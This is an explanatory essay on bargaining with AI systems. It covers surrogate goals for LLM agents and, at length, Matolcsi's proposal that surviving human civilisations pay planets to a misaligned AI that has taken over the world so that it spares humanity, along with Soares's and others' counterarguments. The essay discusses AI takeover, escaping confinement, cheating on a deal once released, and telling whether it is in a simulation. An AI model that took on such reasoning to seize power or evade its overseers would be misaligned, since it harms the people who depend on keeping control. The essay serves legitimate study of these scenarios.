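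This limits the damage, but Bob still concedes as much to Alice, and as often, as before. Alice therefore has no reason to resist the change, whereas she would lose what she could have extracted if Bob committed never to give in. Bob also doesn't need to know how strong his bargaining position is.

The surrogate goal has to be credible. If Alice doubts that Bob cares about the token, or never learns of it, she will threaten his money as before. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* therefore tries to make agents built on language models respond to threats against the surrogate goal as they do to threats against the original goal. If the agents have no contact, Alice can learn about the token only by predicting Bob in detail. In ECL she has no such model of him, so the token protects him only if agents like her would guess that agents like him had chosen it.

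## A worked case: paying a misaligned AI to spare humanity

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposed a trade that depends on prediction and has very large stakes. The seller is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It has taken over the world and could use the Earth for its own purposes. The buyers are humans in other possible worlds who solved the alignment problem by building a superintelligent AI that shares their goals. They then settled much of the universe, and they offer the misaligned AI planets if it leaves people alive.

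### Ten planets for one

The successful humans would simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistically enough that a young AI couldn't tell it was in a simulation. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and binds itself to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the humans give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people instead, or first tries to find out whether its world is real, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that has really taken over can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to do what earns the reward.

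Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would pay 2 planets if it left only some humans alive and free, and up to 10 extra for improvements to Earth. He calls 10 a made-up number, which the winners could raise once they knew more.

He thinks his proposal is basically the same as an acausal trade between the worlds where humans win and the worlds where they lose. The AI in a losing world spares people because it expects winners to reward AIs that do so, and the winners provide the reward because AIs that expect it will spare people. The winners could have filled those planets with things they value, so humans survive in one world by giving up resources in another.

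Simulations are one way for the winners to learn what such an AI would do. The number of simulations doesn't matter in itself to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, because it values getting 10 planets for each of a million simulations the same as getting 10 million planets for one accurate prediction. Matolcsi would still run many, in case the first AI to take over reasons less consistently and cooperates only if it thinks it is probably in a simulation.

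### The least the AI can accept

Let p be the share of worlds that humans win, so that the AI wins the remaining 1 − p. Suppose the AI gives up one planet in each world it wins and receives n planets in each world it loses. If it values planets linearly and both sides keep their word, it gains when

p × n > 1 − p

and so its floor is (1 − p)/p planets.

If humans win 20% of the time, the AI needs more than 4 planets. An offer of 10 planets is enough if humans win more than one time in eleven (about 9%).

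The AI may doubt that the winners will pay, since by then they are safe. One commenter on Matolcsi's post compares his promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners will pay, the smallest payment it will accept doubles. It then needs more than 8 planets if humans have a 20% chance of winning, and 10 planets are enough only if that chance is above one in six.

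The AI may lose more from delay than from giving up a planet. Its fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a base for building space probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable, so sparing humanity could slow it down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for expanding alien civilisations that might claim some of the space first, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach. The table uses that upper figure and assumes that the winners' universe is the same size as the AI's.

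| Share of worlds that humans win | Planets the AI needs for one planet | Share of the winners' universe it needs for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 25 million |
| 9.1% | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | All of it |

Matolcsi thinks it would be fairly easy to find enough people willing to give up about a ten-millionth of humanity's resources. That would compensate the AI for a year's delay if humans win at least 9% of the time. The delay could be closer to a month, according to one estimate quoted in the comments.

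A payment of this size would not protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi concedes that if killing many people made the AI more likely to win, the chance of controlling the universe would matter far more to it than a few planets.

### How often humans win

Soares replied that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of worlds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches whenever a quantum event could turn out in more than one way. But if the difficulty of alignment has already almost settled the outcome, humans succeed in nearly every branch or in almost none. Someone who doesn't know which might reasonably say 20%, although the actual share of branches where humans succeed is close to 0% or 100%.

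Soares gave the example of a humanity that needs 75 coincidences, each with even odds, to win. Humans then win in one branch out of 2⁷⁵, and the AI needs about 4×10²² planets for each one it gives up. That is roughly one planet for every star in the reachable universe. He later explained that he chose 75 because at that point the winners would have to hand over everything they own to buy a single star, and that it was not an estimate. If the AI also loses a year, the winners run out of resources much sooner, at about 27 coincidences using Matolcsi's figure for the loss from delay and 33 using Ord's.

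Matolcsi and a commenter named Ryan argue that nobody who works on AI safety, as Soares does, should believe the share is as low as one in 2⁷⁵. Ryan supposes that Soares is 35 and that his existence makes an AI takeover less likely by one in 10 billion. A tiny chance event 35 years ago could have led to a different person being born instead, so one such event can change the odds of a takeover by one in 10 billion, which is far more than one in 2⁷⁵. If chance events mattered so little, Soares would do more good by fighting malaria. Soares answers that an outcome can be settled without anyone knowing which way, and that this gives people no reason to stop working for the better one. He agrees that 75 coincidences would very likely have been enough 50 years ago. His best guess is that they wouldn't now save a world that is on course to lose, but he holds this view loosely.

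Even if Ryan is right, a share of one in 10 billion isn't enough to compensate for a year's delay. The winners could give 10 billion planets, but on Ord's figure the delay would require twice as much as they own.

Matolcsi also thinks the relevant worlds needn't have split off recently. Any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same scheme would count, even one whose history diverged 200 years ago. Including these civilisations raises the share of winners and lowers the AI's floor. But Soares points out that more distant winners care less about us and have many more losing worlds to rescue, so they will offer less for each.

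### The most that humans will pay

Suppose humans value planets linearly too, and count a surviving Earth as one more planet. In the worlds they lose, the trade gains them one planet, and in the worlds they win, it costs them n. They gain overall only if

n < (1 − p)/p

which is exactly the AI's floor, so no price benefits both sides. Each side is just exchanging planets in one kind of world for planets in the other.

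The trade can work only if humans value the survival of people on Earth far more than an extra planet. If they value it as much as V extra planets, the most they would offer is V times the least the AI would accept. If V is 1 million and humans win 20% of the time, any offer between 4 and 4 million planets benefits both sides.

Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing. He makes the offer on behalf of the part of him that doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He expects that in any good future some people will still feel this way, and they could trade from their own share without asking the utilitarians. Soares guesses that one big universe is worth more than two half its size, because people can do more together than apart. On that view, the most that humans would offer is less than the least the AI would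 accept.

There may also be better uses for the planets. A commenter suggests that winners who want more people to have lived through this century could recreate the Earth in their own universe. Suppose humans win in 20% of worlds and give the AI its minimum of 4 planets in each, which saves one Earth in each of the other 80%. Using those 4 planets for 4 new Earths would give the same average number of inhabited Earths. If the AI requires more than 4 planets, building new Earths produces more. If a simulated Earth needs much less than a planet's worth of resources, building produces far more.

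The trade therefore makes sense only for someone who minds that people in the losing worlds are killed and doesn't think new lives elsewhere make up for it. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post doubts that this is consistent. The commenter argues that if the universe is large enough to contain many copies of our society, our society continues somewhere whatever happens here, and someone who wants as many copies as possible should just make more. Matolcsi thinks this is probably right, but says the intuition that new lives don't make up for the deaths still has much more than a hundred-millionth of the influence over his choices, which is enough to justify the trade.

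### Whether the AI could ask for more

If V is 1 million and humans win 20% of the time, an offer of 10 planets is just above the least the AI would accept and leaves humans with almost the whole gain. The Nash solution would set the offer at about 2 million planets. In either case, the AI gives up one planet to spare humanity.

The AI has some grounds for holding out for more, because nobody else can sell the survival of the people in its world. This wouldn't be a threat under the usual test, since the AI would use the Earth for paperclips even if nobody could pay it. If the winners can predict that it would refuse 10 planets and accept 1,000, those who care enough about its victims have a reason to offer 1,000.

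The winners have some advantages too. They decide what to give the AI after learning how it behaves, and they can use their planets for worlds whose AIs ask for less. If an AI isn't sure how much the winners care about survival, it risks getting nothing by asking for too much.

But the winners also risk offering too little. Suppose they offer 10 planets because they think humans win 20% of the time, and the true share is 5%. The AI refuses because it needs more than 19 planets, even though humans with a V of 1 million would have gained from paying any amount up to 19 million planets. Matolcsi therefore wants the payment to exceed the AI's cost by a wide margin.

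Other buyers could also force humans to offer more. Soares imagines an AI in another losing world that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one turns its last planet into staples. But a rival with linear values isn't much competition, because once we weight each world by how common it is, the rival can't offer more for a planet than the planet is already worth to its owner. Only someone who wants this Earth in particular would offer more, and Matolcsi thinks few besides humans do.

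Humans can ask for more if the AI mainly wants to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human goals. It would get a 50% chance if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it did neither. If humans win 20% of worlds, handing over power instead of only sparing people raises the AI's overall chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The handover is worthwhile for the AI if it adds less than 12.5 points of risk in the worlds the AI controls. But commenters pointed out that others could bid against humans for the same AI's cooperation, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan was less likely to work.

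The size of the offer can also depend on what the AI wants. If the AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets instead of 10, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that can't feel anything. If the AI wants something that humans consider an atrocity and will accept no substitute, no deal may be possible.

### Whether the payment depends on the AI's choice

In 2022 Soares argued that we shouldn't hope a misaligned AI would leave humanity a few stars just because it follows a decision theory such as FDT. Such an agent has no goodwill towards others who reason the same way, and it cooperates only when being the kind of agent that cooperates gets it more of what it wants.

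In the earlier case, humans offer to release an AI in return for half the universe. Soares thinks the AI would hack its way out, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can't. The humans study its code without fully understanding it and decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep the deal. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, so they let it out. But they would also have released an AI that intended to cheat, because it would have looked the same to them. Once free, the AI can work out that its decision to keep the deal or break it made no difference to its release, so it keeps everything.

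The humans estimate a 50% chance that the AI will pay, but its release didn't depend on whether it would. If its release had depended on that even slightly, the AI might still pay a small amount. If the humans asked for only one star, the AI should pay as long as doing so made its release more likely by more than about one in 4×10²². Soares expects that a superintelligence that studied the humans closely could rule out even that much dependence. He adds that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to make such a deal could probably build an aligned AI instead.

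He also considered a plan in which humans use their half of the universe to simulate the AI and reward it for paying. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI gets 51% by paying and 100% by refusing.

Matolcsi's proposal avoids both problems. The planets come from worlds the misaligned AI never controlled, and the humans who give them have an aligned superintelligence to check what the misaligned AI would do. Soares agreed in the comments that humans who survive in some worlds can offer something of value to an AI in others, but he doubted that they would have enough to offer.

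The AI's decision to spare people must also depend on whether the winners will pay, and Ryan sees a difficulty there. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict the winners well. If its early choices don't depend on what the winners will do, paying can't protect anyone, and winners who know this have no reason to pay. Ryan thinks a clear and binding commitment by humans might help, because the AI would then have less to predict.

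### Which AIs to pay

The winners don't know which AI took over in any particular losing world. Soares pointed out that one might want paperclips, another giant gold obelisks, and so on. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe such an AI, which allows for about 10³⁰ different AIs, too many for any civilisation to give each one 10 planets.

Matolcsi replies that the winners can choose one at random. Suppose there are N equally common kinds of AI. Each kind wins (1 − p)/N of all worlds. If winners in different branches choose independently, each kind also receives payment in p/N of all worlds. It gains from the trade if

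(p/N) × n > (1 − p)/N

and N cancels. With 1,000 kinds of AI and humans winning 20% of the time, each kind gives up a planet in 0.08% of worlds and receives 10 planets in 0.02%. That works out at 2.5 planets received for each one given up, as it would if there were only one kind.

This works only if the winners choose from roughly the AIs that really arise. Soares compared their task to working out where every particle of a gas is, long after the gas has spread out from one corner of a chamber. Many arrangements look plausible, but it is hard to find one that could really have come from that corner. If only a fraction s of the winners' choices are AIs that arise somewhere, the floor becomes (1 − p)/(p × s). Soares thought it likely that the winners' uncertainty would exceed the real variety by at least 50 bits, and 50 bits would multiply the floor by about 10¹⁵. With 1,000 excess bits, the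 winners' planets would buy practically nothing.

Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same problem. A young AI doesn't know whether a world like its own would arise naturally or only in the imperfect guesses of some simulator. Suppose it knows only that living civilisations win half the time and that each winner runs two simulations in which the AI takes over. It should then assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation. Details such as the strength of gravity or the name of its maker shouldn't change this figure, because the AI can't tell which details are more likely in a real world.

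Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the question, with a panel of judges to decide. While the two were working out the terms, Soares conceded the point. He now accepts that AIs should take the deal if the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs' values don't differ predictably from those of the real ones. Another commenter still thought Soares's original argument was correct.

Soares also conceded that winners could avoid guessing by waiting until aliens in their own region were about to lose control of an AI. But then, he argued, they wouldn't need a simulation. They could approach the AI openly and offer it a star for a stored copy of the aliens it had destroyed. He thinks a misaligned AI is more likely to sell stored copies of humanity than to leave people alive on Earth, and that some buyers would want the copies for reasons of their own. The AI could store a copy without sparing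 the planet or slowing down, so it would accept far less in return.

### Insurance before and after the odds are known

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Ryan described the trade as insurance that many civilisations take out before they know how well they will do. In his example, three planets each face an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover, and the inhabitants of each would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. Without a deal, the inhabitants of each planet have a 50% chance of survival. If the survivors give resources to the AIs on the other planets in exchange for sparing people, everyone dies only if AIs take over all three planets, which has a probability of 12.5%.

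Soares objects that the more competent civilisations can improve their estimates by thinking a little longer and will then leave the pool, just as nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Ryan replies that people would gladly have joined the pool at age ten, before any of them had started smoking.

The minimum number of planets the AI would accept can depend heavily on whether the deal is judged before or after learning how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, so that 99.9% of civilisations like ours succeed, and a 50% chance that it is hard and only 0.1% do. Before anyone knows which is true, humans have a 50% chance of winning, and the AI's minimum is one planet. An AI that has taken over and worked out that alignment is hard needs 999. If alignment is easy, the humans who win find that there are hardly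 any losing worlds to save, so they would mostly be giving up planets for disasters that never happened. The trade works at one planet only if both sides are updateless.

Soares accepts this kind of reasoning in some cases. For example, he would make a payment that depends on a digit of pi while ignoring what he knows about the digit. But a civilisation's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons, so it can't easily ignore what it knows about its own competence. He compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. He also thinks competent civilisations could buy better insurance. For instance, if a small group among them might release a dangerous AI, they could probably work out exactly what that AI would want and offer to pay it directly.

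Ryan answers that the pool could consist only of civilisations that look about as likely to succeed as ours does now, with none obviously more competent than we are. Even if alignment turned out to be hard, he would expect more than 0.1% of them to survive, which he thinks would be enough to rescue the others.

Soares suspects that civilisations' failures may be much more closely linked than Ryan assumes, and he worries that alien members might buy something other than the kind of survival people want. He still works through the sums on Ryan's assumptions. If each survivor gives a millionth of its resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AI takes another factor of a thousand to cover costs and make the deal attractive, then each losing civilisation gets about a trillionth of its universe. By Soares's earlier reckoning of what a star costs, that is tens of billions of stars,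 easily enough to make up for the AI giving up the Earth. On Ord's figure, it would cover a delay of about two days.
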